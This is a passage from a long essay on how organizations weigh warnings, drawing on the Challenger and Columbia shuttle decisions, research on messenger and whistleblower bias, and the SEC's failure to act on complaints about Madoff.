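NASA had grounds to question the 53°F limit, which was only the temperature of the coldest flight so far. Four motors fired on the ground at 47 to 52°F had shown no blow-by, and a test with cold gas at 30°F had shown no leak. Both results were weaker than they looked, because workers had repaired the putty in the ground motors by hand and the cold-gas test used a solid block of metal that couldn't bend like a joint. But an engineer hearing these results for the first time at ten at night could reasonably have been unsure.

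McDonald told the Presidential Commission that he could see why NASA disputed 53°F, but not why it would accept anything below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he understood the motor to be qualified. This was probably the best argument available that night, because it did not require an estimate of probability, only the fact that nobody had shown that the booster worked at 29°F. McDonald pressed the argument with the NASA managers in Florida while the line to Utah was muted.

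### Did the engineers argue badly?

The flight records could have settled the question about temperature, but the managers on the call compared only the flights that had O-ring damage. The Presidential Commission later included the flights without damage in the comparison.

| Ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

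The first column alone shows almost as many damaged flights in warm weather as in cold, so temperature seemed not to matter. Adding the second column gives a damage rate of 100% in cold weather and 15% in warm. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the evidence because people chose the line between cold and warm after seeing the data.

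Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, blamed the engineers for not making this comparison. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that none of their 13 charts showed both temperature and damage for all the flights, and that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing a simple graph that did. The engineers had also weakened their case by showing temperatures for only two flights, which invited the comparison with the one at 75°F.

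*Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002) replies that the engineers didn't have the data for such a graph. They knew the calculated ring temperatures for only those two flights. In September, Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures, along with much else, and received nothing. The paper also argues that Tufte plotted the wrong things. His vertical axis adds up several kinds of damage, while the engineers feared that a cold ring wouldn't seal in the first place. According to the paper, his horizontal axis mixes air temperatures with ring temperatures. This last objection is harder to judge, because the Presidential Commission describes all of its figures as ring temperatures.

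Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but within a month of the accident, long before Tufte criticized the charts, he had told the Commission that his requests for test data went unanswered. Tufte wanted the right comparison, but two large organizations had a year to make it, and it seems unfair to put most of the blame on a few engineers who had an hour. It is also far from certain that a graph would have stopped the launch. The engineers had already convinced their own managers without one, but the managers changed their minds when the customer objected.

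According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers believed that no shuttle should fly until the joint was fixed, but NASA had decided in August to keep flying, so the engineers fell back on a temperature limit of 53°F. Blow-by at 75°F was a sign that the joint could leak in any weather, which would make the shuttle more dangerous, but on the call it weakened their case for a temperature limit.

### What the numbers would have been

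Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989), worked out in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* what the earlier flights implied. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with some other quantity. If p is the chance of O-ring damage, the model is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × temperature

The flight records determine a and b. Because b comes out negative, the chance of damage rises as the temperature falls. All seven damaged flights had returned safely, so the three also estimated how often damage would lead both rings to fail. At 31°F, about the temperature at launch, they put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at at least 13%. Waiting until it was 60°F would have cut this to about 2%.

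On those figures, a delay would have been worthwhile unless it did more than about a ninth as much harm as losing a shuttle and its crew, so any reasonable threshold for acting would have ruled out the launch.

The estimate is uncertain because it extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight. Different assumptions about the curve give different answers even for ordinary damage. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) estimates an 87% chance that at least one ring would be damaged at 31°F, with a range of 62% to 99%, if the model starts from engineers' beliefs about cold rubber. Without those beliefs, the model gives 99%, with a range of 89% to 100%. An earlier analysis by the statistician David Draper allowed for uncertainty about which of several equations was correct and gave a range of 33% to 100%, according to *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024).

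Even the low end of Draper's range is alarming, so the decision didn't require a precise figure. Boisjoly truthfully said that night that he couldn't quantify the danger. But NASA and Thiokol together could have quantified it months earlier with a method statisticians already used, and the Presidential Commission found that neither had done the analysis.

### How damage came to look normal

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to please a major customer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different and in some ways more worrying explanation. She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, which called for numbers and tests. Boisjoly, an experienced engineer, judged that the soot on one flight looked much worse than on another, but he couldn't support this in the way the rules required.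 People who were trying to be rigorous therefore treated his judgment as an opinion and set it aside.

Vaughan called the longer process the normalization of deviance. When a system does something it was never designed to do and nothing terrible follows, people come to treat it as normal. The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. After gas burned 0.053 inches into one in 1981, engineers calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches and showed in the laboratory that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. They then considered erosion to be within limits. When a ring in the nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches in 1985, they attributed it to a faulty leak check, changed the check and kept flying. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next pull seem safer.

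People tend to read too much into safe flights. NASA's management had put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch. Yet even if the risk were 1 in 35, the program would get through 24 flights without a loss about half the time, and Challenger's last flight was the program's 25th. A safe return is about 97% as likely at that level of risk as with a perfect shuttle, so a single success should barely change anyone's opinion.

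Vaughan's account seems strongest on the years before the teleconference, when damage became acceptable one flight at a time. It explains less well why Lund changed his mind in half an hour. Pressure from Marshall probably mattered more to that decision than the earlier acceptance of damage.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of this idea in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). A near miss is a dangerous event that happens to end well. In one experiment, students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped some checks on an unmanned spacecraft because time was short. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings: the mission succeeded, it failed because of a design flaw, or the flaw appeared and the spacecraft survived only because it happened to be facing the right way. People rated the manager about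 as well after the near miss as after the success, and worse after the failure.

In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on with a dust storm in the forecast. All were told the same probability that driving through a storm would wreck the rover. Those who also heard that earlier drives had caused no damage were more willing to go. Feeling safer after a success can be sensible when the odds are unknown, but these participants knew the odds and felt safer anyway.

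These were hypothetical choices with no lives at stake, and the effect isn't inevitable. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people become more careful when the description of a near miss stresses how close the disaster came. An engineer could describe the same flight as "the joint held" or as "the first ring failed and we were down to the last one."

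### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but couldn't tell exactly where the foam had hit or how much damage it had done. The US military had cameras that might have shown the wing in orbit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published its report that August, counted three separate requests for such images. One came from Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the strike. "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" he wrote in an email. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, tried to find out who had a formal requirement for the images. She didn't ask Rocha's team, and the people she did ask didn't know of one. On January 22, NASA withdrew the request that had reached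 the Defense Department. Rocha drafted an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", showed it to a colleague and never sent it.

The engineers had to show that they needed the pictures before they could get them, which they couldn't do without the pictures. The Board noted that engineers once again had to prove that a situation was unsafe. In one respect this was a worse failure than Challenger. Boisjoly's critics could say that no decisive test was available overnight, but here a test that required fairly few resources was available for days. In the brake example, a test was worth doing even at an 8% chance of danger, whereas Columbia's managers wanted something closer to proof before seeking pictures.

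Columbia's managers had reasons to be calm. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the missions with usable pictures, and every one of those shuttles had landed. Rocha's own team reported that its analysis showed no threat to the flight, though it relied on a computer model that engineers had calibrated with pieces hundreds of times smaller. Ham also doubted that anyone could do much about serious damage. At the Board's request, NASA later studied this and found that a rescue by another shuttle would have been very hard but perhaps possible, if managers had known about the damage early enough.

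On February 1, hot gas entered the wing as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere. The shuttle broke up over Texas, and its seven astronauts died. That July, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a section of wing edge, and the foam punched a hole about 16 inches across.

### What NASA changed about dissent

The Board wanted technical safety requirements to be controlled by people who weren't also responsible for schedule and cost. NASA gave its engineering and safety staff lines of authority separate from those of the project managers. It also wrote a procedure for disagreement. A team member who loses an argument can agree, disagree but support the decision, or file a formal dissent. If they dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends. They present this together to the next level of management, which has to decide and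 explain its decision in writing. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal, up to the head of the agency.

This would have addressed one of the clearest failures before Challenger, which was that the people who could stop the launch never heard that there had been an argument. It might not have helped Boisjoly, who would have had to file a dissent against his own employer's recommendation late at night.

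The new arrangements got a public test in June 2006. NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might again come off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Astronauts could now inspect the heat shield in orbit and, if they found damage, wait at the space station for rescue. O'Connor and Scolese put their objections on record and didn't appeal.

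Discovery landed safely, as did every shuttle after it. The 22 flights between the loss of Columbia and the end of the program are roughly as weak a proof of safety as the 24 before Challenger. The better evidence for the procedure is that in 2006 the person making the decision knew who disagreed and why, and the crew had a fallback if the objectors were right.

### Making unease testable

It is more useful for the manager with the uneasy colleague to start by asking what the colleague expects to see if the worry is right than to ask for a probability. Boisjoly could have answered in early 1985 that, if cold was the cause, colder flights should have more soot behind the first ring, and most warm flights should have little or none.

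The manager can then ask what evidence would show it. For Challenger, that meant the launch temperature of every flight, damaged or not, and tests of a joint that could bend as it did in flight, at the temperatures that might occur on the pad. Collecting the launch temperatures would have taken some searching through records, and the tests would have been expensive. Thompson took a step between the two, using plates to turn a suspicion about soot into measurements at three temperatures within about two months.

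It also helps to ask in advance what would change the colleague's mind. If Boisjoly had said that he would withdraw his objection after a realistic joint sealed at 30°F, everyone would have known before the call that the solid metal block didn't meet his condition. People who want to go ahead should have to answer the same question. If Columbia's managers had been asked in January 2003 what would convince them that the wing was damaged, they would probably have had to mention pictures.

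There is little direct evidence on how well such questions work in engineering, and they can easily look good when applied to disasters whose causes are now known. Evidence from other fields is encouraging. The psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the cognitive interview, in which witnesses mentally return to the scene and report whatever they remember before the interviewer asks anything specific. Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010), in *The Cognitive Interview*, combined 25 years of studies and found that it produces many more correct details than an ordinary interview, with a small increase in wrong ones. A manager wants roughly the same result when questioning a colleague who says a valve feels wrong.

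In hospitals, nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the standard measurements show it. In *Nurses' 'Worry' as Predictor of Deteriorating Surgical Ward Patients* (2016), Gooske Douw and colleagues broke this worry down into nine signs, such as changes in breathing or new agitation. Adding nurses' worry to the usual score based on vital signs improved predictions of which patients would need intensive care or die.

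Whether a hunch deserves this much effort depends on who has it. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition is worth trusting when a field has stable patterns and the person has had many chances to learn them from feedback. A person's confidence in a hunch is a poor guide to whether it is right. Boisjoly had examined the burned joints himself, which gave his judgment of the soot some weight, but nobody had experience launching at 29°F.

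The questions can also do harm if the manager treats a poor answer as good news. NASA did ask Boisjoly for numbers, but by then he had spent months failing to get the data he needed to produce them. An engineer without the data can't produce numbers for a dangerous part any more than for a safe one, so the failure to answer is almost no evidence either way.

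## How opinions of the messenger change the reading of the message

The brake company's manager has a good reason to give the competitor's warning little weight, since the competitor also complains about most valves that have nothing wrong with them. But the manager may also dislike the competitor, and that dislike can lower the weight further without the manager noticing. The two reasons look the same from the outside, because in both cases a rival sends a warning and the manager doesn't act on it.

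Checking the content shows the difference. If people still give the rubber's rating less weight than they would have if it had come from the colleague, even though the purchase records confirmed it, the remaining discount is prejudice.

An experiment could detect this effect by giving people the same message from different senders, letting them verify it, and then measuring how much they believed it or what they did about it. The best-known experiments have only some of these features, so each rules out only some innocent explanations.

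### Criticism from outsiders

*It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002) reports three experiments on how people respond to criticism of their group. Australians read the same script criticizing Australia, but some were told that the speaker was Australian and others that the speaker was a foreigner. Those who thought the criticism came from a foreigner took it worse. Matthew Hornsey calls this the intergroup sensitivity effect, and according to the University of Queensland (2004), similar research found it among Queenslanders, Muslims and university students.

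This could be sensible discounting, since a foreigner probably knows less about Australia than an Australian does. Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, ran three more experiments to test whether the effect came from people's attachment to their group or from doubts about the critic's experience. Foreign critics who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met as much defensiveness as those who had never been there.

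That is better evidence of prejudice, because it shows that the critic's ignorance wasn't why participants discounted the criticism. It doesn't exclude suspicion of the critic's motive, as a reader might think that even a well-informed foreigner wants to run the country down. Participants also had no way to check the criticism, which concerned a whole nation rather than a rubber part.

Thürmer and McCrea (2021) point out in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* that most of the early experiments also had too few participants to measure the effect reliably, and that they recorded only opinions, which people can give without sacrificing anything. They ran a larger, preregistered experiment in which participants saw criticism of their own group or an unrelated group, from either a member of the criticized group or an outsider. People again reacted worse to the outsider, in both what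 they said and what they did. FORRT's atlas lists this as a successful replication of an earlier study. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) also replicated the effect, among African American, European American and Latinx university students.

Thürmer and McCrea had expected that only people strongly attached to the criticized group would make a sacrifice to respond to the criticism. But the effect was even larger among bystanders, who had no group to defend. This fits a general norm that outsiders shouldn't criticize other people's groups. If that is the explanation, giving the competitor's letter to a neutral referee would solve only part of the problem, because the referee may also think it improper for a rival to attack the valve.

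Insiders can also lose their advantage over outsiders when they criticize a group. Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005), in *Keeping it in-house*, found that people considered it less appropriate for members to criticize their group in front of outsiders. In two studies, Tarrant and Campbell's *Responses to within-group criticism* found that critics who had broken a norm of their own group got worse evaluations than critics who had kept to it. An engineer who goes to a regulator, or who already has a reputation for being difficult, may therefore be treated more like a competitor than a colleague.

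Some experiments have had more hopeful results. *Who says we are bad people* (2010) found that people can be surprisingly responsive to outside criticism, particularly when doing nothing might make others think badly of them. Rösler and colleagues (2021) suggest that even outsiders may provoke less defensiveness if they criticize a group's competence rather than its morality. If so, a letter that says the seal has the wrong rating would be better received than one that says the company doesn't care about its passengers. It's unclear whether this applies to engineers, who may take criticism of their competence more personally than criticism of their morals.

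### People who bring bad news

In the experiments on group criticism, people could disagree with what the critic said. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) ruled this out in the first of its eleven experiments by using a random draw. Big Think's *“Shooting the messenger” is a real condition* describes one such set-up, in which participants could win an extra $2 depending on a number that a research assistant picked. Participants who got bad news found the person who delivered it less likeable, even though that person had no influence on the result.

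In the later experiments, people disliked the messenger but not a bystander, and they disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected. John and colleagues think that people try to make sense of chance events by looking for someone who could have intended them. In line with this, participants who disliked the messenger more also tended to believe that the messenger had bad motives. The dislike shrank when the experimenters made it clear that the messenger meant well.

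These experiments isolate prejudice better than the ones on outsiders, because people have no rational reason to dislike an innocent messenger. But the experiments measured liking, and a person can dislike a messenger and still believe the message. Participants who lost the $2 presumably knew they had lost it. A warning about a valve leaves much more room for doubt, so dislike may well do more harm there, but the experiments don't measure that.

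A friendly source may come to seem hostile after giving a warning, because bringing bad news can make someone look like an opponent. A manager who hears on Wednesday that a valve "doesn't feel right" may by Friday remember that the colleague who said so never liked the project. A competitor who gives a warning can do little to avoid seeming hostile by professing good intentions, since the manager knows about the contract they are competing for.

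*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compares how employees fare when they challenge the way things are done and when they support it. The Institute for PR describes three studies. In the first, a survey covering 281 restaurants, their managers and the managers' supervisors, those who spoke up in support got better performance ratings and those who challenged got worse ones. In the second, 45 business students and working professionals played the part of a manager and read what an employee had said. They rated a challenging employee as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer than a supportive one, and were less likely to accept the challenger's ideas. In the third, 51 teams of four undergraduates worked on a business planning task. Team leaders again gave lower ratings to members who challenged them and endorsed fewer of their suggestions.

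The workplace survey and the two experiments agree, which is reassuring because each makes up for a weakness of the others. The survey involved real jobs, but weaker employees might simply complain more. The experiments could rule that out, but nobody's career depended on the ratings. But none of the three can separate prejudice from disagreement, because the challenging employee and the supportive one said different things. A manager who turns down a challenge may have disliked the person or just thought the existing plan was better. A cleaner test would have two employees raise the same objection, one known for challenging and the other for supporting.

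*Speaking up and moving up*, a study by other researchers that combines a survey with two experiments, found, however, that people gave higher status to employees who spoke up, because those employees seemed more confident, competent and helpful to others. Both results could be right, since colleagues may respect someone for objecting to a plan while the person responsible for the plan rates them lower. When the objection is a safety warning, the person responsible for the plan is usually the one who decides what to do about it.

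A manager may completely trust a colleague of fifteen years and still not want to hear that colleague's warning about a valve. MacMillan and colleagues (2020) studied "prohibitive voice", which means pointing out something that could harm the organization, as opposed to suggesting an improvement. They expected employees with strong relationships to their leaders to raise such concerns more often, and leaders to be more receptive to those employees' concerns. Hurst, one of the researchers, told the University of Notre Dame that "neither was true."

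### Accusations without a name

Anonymous reports leave the reader with no identity to like or dislike. The best-known experiment on them is no longer usable evidence, because the journal retracted it in 2015. In *Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats*, Hunton and Rose (2011) described how 83 experienced members of audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's accounts, judged an allegation that executives had committed fraud. According to the article, they believed anonymous allegations less and spent less on investigating them. Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015) reports that James Hunton, who had produced the data, never supplied evidence that they were valid. His university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies. Jacob Rose, the co-author, had asked for the retraction.

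Cynthia Guthrie had meanwhile adapted the experiment in *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source* (2008), testing 47 chief audit executives, who run companies' internal audit departments, and 47 of their deputies. All of them read a case about an allegation of false accounting, which was made anonymously in only some versions. Those who read the anonymous report found it less credible than the others found theirs, but gave its investigation about the same resources. Their comments suggest that they deliberately set aside their doubts because they meant to investigate the allegation fully anyway.

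Guthrie also varied how the fraud had worked. In one version the culprits exploited serious weaknesses in financial controls that the company had previously evaluated, which reflected badly on the auditors. In the other they got around the controls. The auditors found the first story less credible. They may have been protecting themselves, although an auditor who really had examined the controls would have some reason to think them sound. *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012), a later article on the same design with 79 participants, reported that the auditors spent more on investigating the story they found less credible. The 2008 summary had found no significant difference in spending.

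Organizations are often right to spend as much on checking a report they doubt as on checking one they believe, as with the valve test, though this can look inconsistent. An auditor who doubts an anonymous report can reasonably conclude that it needs checking, and the check will cost the same as if the auditor believed the report.

Credibility may also depend on whether the investigator can write back. Young, Courtney and colleagues (2020) reported in *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* that anonymous informants were seen as less credible than named ones when communication went only one way. When it went both ways, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Two-way messaging would be an easy remedy if it worked, since a message system can pass questions to informants without revealing their identity.

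Jacob Young's doctoral dissertation, *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system* (2015), describes what appears to be the same experiment in much more detail. Most of the 301 participants were compliance officers, fraud examiners, accountants and others who deal with such reports for a living. Each read an exchange of messages between an investigator and an employee of a fictional glass-coating company. The employee said that the chief executive wanted to backdate sales invoices, which would move about $2 million of revenue into the previous year. Participants rated the report's credibility from 0 to 100 and decided how much of a $100,000 budget to spend on investigating it. Any money left over would go to a compliance program that the company badly needed.

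Some participants read messages from a named employee and others from an anonymous one. Young also varied how much information the employee gave at first and what happened when the investigator asked for more.

| What the employee did | Credibility, anonymous | Credibility, named | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a full account, then didn't reply | 72.7 | 78.3 | 5.6 |
| Gave a full account, then replied with nothing new | 78.5 | 77.5 | −1.0 |
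| Gave half the account, then the rest when asked | 73.8 | 81.0 | 7.2 |
| Gave half the account, then replied with nothing new | 71.9 | 76.9 | 5.0 |
| Gave half the account, then didn't reply | 64.7 | 80.5 | 15.8 |

Anonymous reports scored an average of 6.5 points (0.4 standard deviations) lower. The 32-point difference reported in the dissertation is the sum of the five gaps.

The evidence that two-way contact closes the gap is weaker than it first appears. Young's main test compared anonymous employees who supplied the missing half with named employees who never replied, and the anonymous employees still scored 5.6 points lower. With about 30 people in each group, the result is consistent with anything from a 1-point advantage for the anonymous employee to a 13-point disadvantage, so it doesn't show that the two were equally credible. In a fairer comparison, where both employees supplied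 the missing half on request, the gap was wider, at 7.2 points.

Averaging the gaps in the table gives a fairer reading: 10.7 points when the employee never replied and 3.7 points when the employee did. Chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in thirteen. Two-way contact probably helps, but researchers should repeat the experiment with more people before a company relies on such contact to make anonymous reports as credible as named ones.

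The last row of the table is the most interesting for vague warnings. A named employee who left out half the details and ignored the investigator's question was rated no lower for it, while an anonymous employee who did the same got the lowest rating of all. Investigators seem to have given the named employee the benefit of the doubt about the missing details, whereas the anonymous employee had no reputation to make up for them. This could be rational, because a named accountant who invents a story about the chief executive has a lot to lose.

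Spending again didn't match the ratings. Anonymous reports got about $60,400 on average and named ones about $60,900, and in the last row the difference was less than $400. Full accounts got about $7,000 more than half accounts. Young offers two explanations for why anonymous and named reports got similar amounts. The alleged fraud was always the same, so participants may have thought it deserved a certain amount of money whoever reported it. They may also have expected an anonymous report to be harder to investigate, which would have offset their doubts about it.

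All these auditors and investigators were making decisions about hypothetical money at a hypothetical company. With real money, a manager might find it harder to fund an inquiry into an anonymous complaint against the boss, though fear of being blamed later could make the manager more willing. The experiments on outsiders and messengers resemble factory conditions even less, because they measured reactions to remarks about a country or the loss of two dollars, and no one could be hurt if the participants judged badly. They are reasonably good evidence that such biases exist, but they can't be used to estimate how many good warnings a brake company loses because of them.

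### Hiding the name

If names distort judgment, a company could remove them before anyone weighs the warning. The Journal of Accountancy suggests a mild version for audit committees. The committee would regularly get a list of all allegations with a summary of each investigation's findings. The list would not show which complaints were anonymous, but members who asked for more about a particular complaint would get all the information about it.

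Masking of this kind differs from anonymity because a rule removes every name, so readers can't infer anything about a sender from a missing name. When informants choose to withhold their own names, readers wonder why, and the reason could be fear or malice. Experiments on anonymous reports therefore can't show how well masking works, and experiments that mask the senders of safety warnings seem to be lacking.

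Even perfect masking would remove useful information, because the manager's opinion of a sender is partly knowledge. The neutral engineer's warning indicated a 30% chance of danger and the competitor's indicated 8%. A manager who received either warning without a name, and thought both senders equally likely, would estimate the chance at about 12%. That is far too low for the engineer's warning, but high enough to make the manager stop the shipment over the competitor's warning, when a manager who knew the sender would rightly have let it go ahead.

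The company could tell the manager some facts about the sender and withhold the rest. Whoever opens the mail might write that the sender has taken apart forty of the valves and has a financial interest in the outcome. The manager would then know about the sender's access and bias but not the old quarrels. But in a small industry, few firms have a cold chamber and a reason to buy a rival's valves, so the manager would probably guess who sent the warning. A wrong guess could do more damage than disclosing the name, since nobody would be in a position to correct it.

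Hiding the sender's name does more harm when the warning is hard to check. The competitor's nine pages lose little without the name, because the manager could still decide what to test and learn who sent them when it is time to ask what they leave out. The colleague's "Doesn't feel right" would give the manager no reason to investigate if it came from an unknown sender. It is worth a conversation because the two have worked together for fifteen years.

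## Warnings from people who stand to gain: Madoff, Wirecard and short sellers

In finance, people who warn of fraud often hope to make money from being right. Some want a reward from the government, and others have bet that the accused company's share price will fall. Such people warned regulators about Bernard Madoff in New York and Wirecard in Munich years before either fraud collapsed.

### Six complaints about Madoff

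Madoff ran a respected stock-trading firm and, less openly, managed billions of dollars for clients, whose statements showed steady but fictitious gains. The client business was a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Madoff confessed in December 2008, and the SEC's *Post-Madoff Reforms* (2009) gives his sentence as 150 years in prison.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, received six substantive complaints about Madoff's investment business and looked into it five times without finding the fraud. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) presented these findings to the Senate from the SEC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within.

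| When | The complaint | What the SEC did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | An unregistered company offers "100%" safe investments and places all the money through Madoff | Made sure the company's customers got their money back, but didn't investigate Madoff |
| 2000, 2001 and 2005 | Harry Markopolos, a fraud analyst, argues that Madoff's returns are impossible | After the 2005 version, investigated mainly whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser |
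| May 2003 | A respected hedge fund manager doubts Madoff's options trading and says nobody can copy the returns | Examined Madoff for a different offense |
| April 2004 | Another firm's internal emails, which SEC examiners come across, explain why Madoff can't be trading the options | Examined Madoff for the same different offense, from another office |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor suspects "a highly sophisticated scheme on a massive scale" | Opened no inquiry of its own |
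| December 2006 and March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" says Madoff mixed a client's billions with the firm's money and keeps two sets of records | Opened no inquiry of its own |

The anonymous investor's complaint was the vaguest. The investor called Madoff's company secretive and mentioned having suspicions, which gave an investigator little to test, but also claimed to have withdrawn more than $5 million. Someone who has already withdrawn the money has acted on the suspicion at some cost and gains little by reporting it, so the letter deserved at least a reply asking what had prompted the withdrawal. The concerned citizen was more specific, but the second set of records was supposedly on a computer that Madoff always carried, so nobody could easily confirm it existed.

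### What the SEC thought of Markopolos

Markopolos had worked for a money manager that competed with Madoff. His 2005 submission, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud," listed about 30 warning signs over 21 pages. Much of it was analysis that others could repeat. The returns were too consistent, and the strategy would have needed an unrealistic volume of options. Markopolos gave two possible explanations. He called it unlikely that Madoff was front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders to profit when those orders move the price) and highly likely that he was running the world's largest Ponzi scheme.

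He had some support inside the agency. According to his own timeline, available from Reg Compliance Watch, an official in the SEC's Boston office called him in September 2001 and asked him to resubmit the case. The case did not reach the New York office until 2005.

Peter Lamore, an examiner there, had recently inspected Madoff's firm. He discussed the submission with a colleague, John Nee, in emails headed *RE: Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* (Lamore and Nee, 2005). Lamore wrote that the author wanted "to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud" and was on "a fishing expedition". An earlier string of emails about a Ponzi scheme had worried him a little, but he was relieved when he read the analysis itself. Nee agreed that a Ponzi scheme was unlikely, but admitted that there was "still a little mystery as to what Madoff does".

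Simona Suh, the staff attorney on the case, told the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) that she was bothered that Markopolos was not an insider and had no personal knowledge of a fraud, and that she hadn't given much thought to the motive or the reward. According to International Business Times' *SEC told to fully probe complaints to bust fraud*, three staff members discounted the complaint because it came from a competitor rather than an employee or investor. Dislike also played a part. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* describes a branch chief who took an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and wouldn't pick up a folder of evidence several inches thick.

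Meaghan Cheung, the branch chief who ran the New York investigation, answered the criticism through her lawyers, Morvillo, Abramowitz, Grand, Iason, Anello & Bohrer. Their *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung* says that a short seller had once sent her a baseless tip just to trade on the bad news. Markopolos kept asking about the investigation, which she had to keep confidential, and within a month he said he would go to the press. His emails, which he later made public, show that in October 2005, about a week before he took the case to the SEC, he told his associates how to profit if a Madoff scandal broke.

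So Markopolos did stand to gain, and Cheung had good reason to be careful about what she told him. But the motive Lamore wrote about was the reward, which should have made the Ponzi allegation more believable. At the time, the SEC could pay informants only in insider-trading cases. Markopolos pointed this out in the covering note to his submission, which was in the email chain Lamore forwarded. He could hope for a reward if Madoff was front-running but not if Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. Someone inventing a case for the reward would have pushed the front-running theory, which Markopolos called unlikely.

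His track record was also more informative than his motive. The Boston office told Cheung that some of his earlier tips had led to very good cases and others had turned out to be nothing, and that he had very good sources but could be too quick to believe them. Suh testified that the team didn't give this record much thought. Even if only one in five of his tips had held up, a 20% chance of a multibillion-dollar fraud would have justified a great deal of checking.

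Suh's objection was better than Lamore's, because an outsider can't testify to what happens inside a firm. But SEC staff could redo an outsider's analysis of published figures, whereas an insider's account often rests on the insider's word. They could also have questioned the people Markopolos named in his report. Suh raised this with Cheung, who said no.

Distrust of Markopolos doesn't fully explain the failure, because the SEC also examined Madoff after two other warnings and still missed the fraud. One came from a well-respected hedge fund manager who complained in 2003. The other came from internal emails whose writers were discussing their own investment and didn't know that the SEC would read them, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

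### The check that would have settled it

Both of those examinations focused on front-running, although the warnings raised the question of whether Madoff was trading at all. When the 2005 complaint arrived, Lamore described it as basically the same allegations the SEC had heard before. Suh understood that the earlier examination had focused on front-running and didn't believe it had covered the Ponzi allegation. She had never worked on a Ponzi case. Her team ruled out front-running on the examiners' advice, then worked mostly on whether Madoff should register as an adviser and whether the funds that invested with him had told their clients enough.

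To find a Ponzi scheme, an investigator has to ask somebody other than the suspect whether the investments exist. The SEC could have asked the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps records of the securities that US brokers hold. Time reports that a January 31, 2005 statement for one fund that invested through Madoff showed $2.5 billion in shares of large US companies. DTC's records show that Madoff held less than $18 million of them, under 1% of the amount on that one statement.

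It is easy to say in hindsight that someone should have called DTC. But SEC staff had thought of outside checks themselves, several times, and had either not finished them or ignored the results:

- In 1992, examiners wanted DTC's records but got them from Madoff instead of from DTC.
- In the first of the two later examinations, staff drafted a request for trading data to the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' own regulator. They never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.
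- In the second, a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for his trades replied that his account had shown no activity in the period. The assistant director assumed that he had traded through a foreign broker.
- In the investigation that began in 2005, NASD reported that Madoff had held no options on a date the staff had asked about. They took it no further. They also drafted a letter to his supposed trading partners in Europe and decided not to send it.

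The last chance came on May 19, 2006, when Madoff testified to Cheung's team. Two days earlier, an NASD official had told the staff they needed to do more homework before questioning him. They went ahead, and Madoff gave them his DTC account number. He later said he had thought "it was the end game, over" and was astonished when nobody called DTC. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* reprints this account from the inspector general's summary.

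Cheung's lawyers argue that she had reason to believe the trades were real. The examiners had told her that Madoff traded in Europe, which seemed to explain why Markopolos couldn't find the trades in the United States. Fairfield Greenwich, Madoff's largest client, said it had checked that he still held its money. The SEC's economists were slow to help, and Cheung had few attorneys. These points are fair, and they explain why she thought fraud was unlikely. But an easy, decisive test can be worth running even when a warning is probably wrong, as with the cold-chamber test of the brake valve. The European banks could also have confirmed or denied that Madoff traded in Europe.

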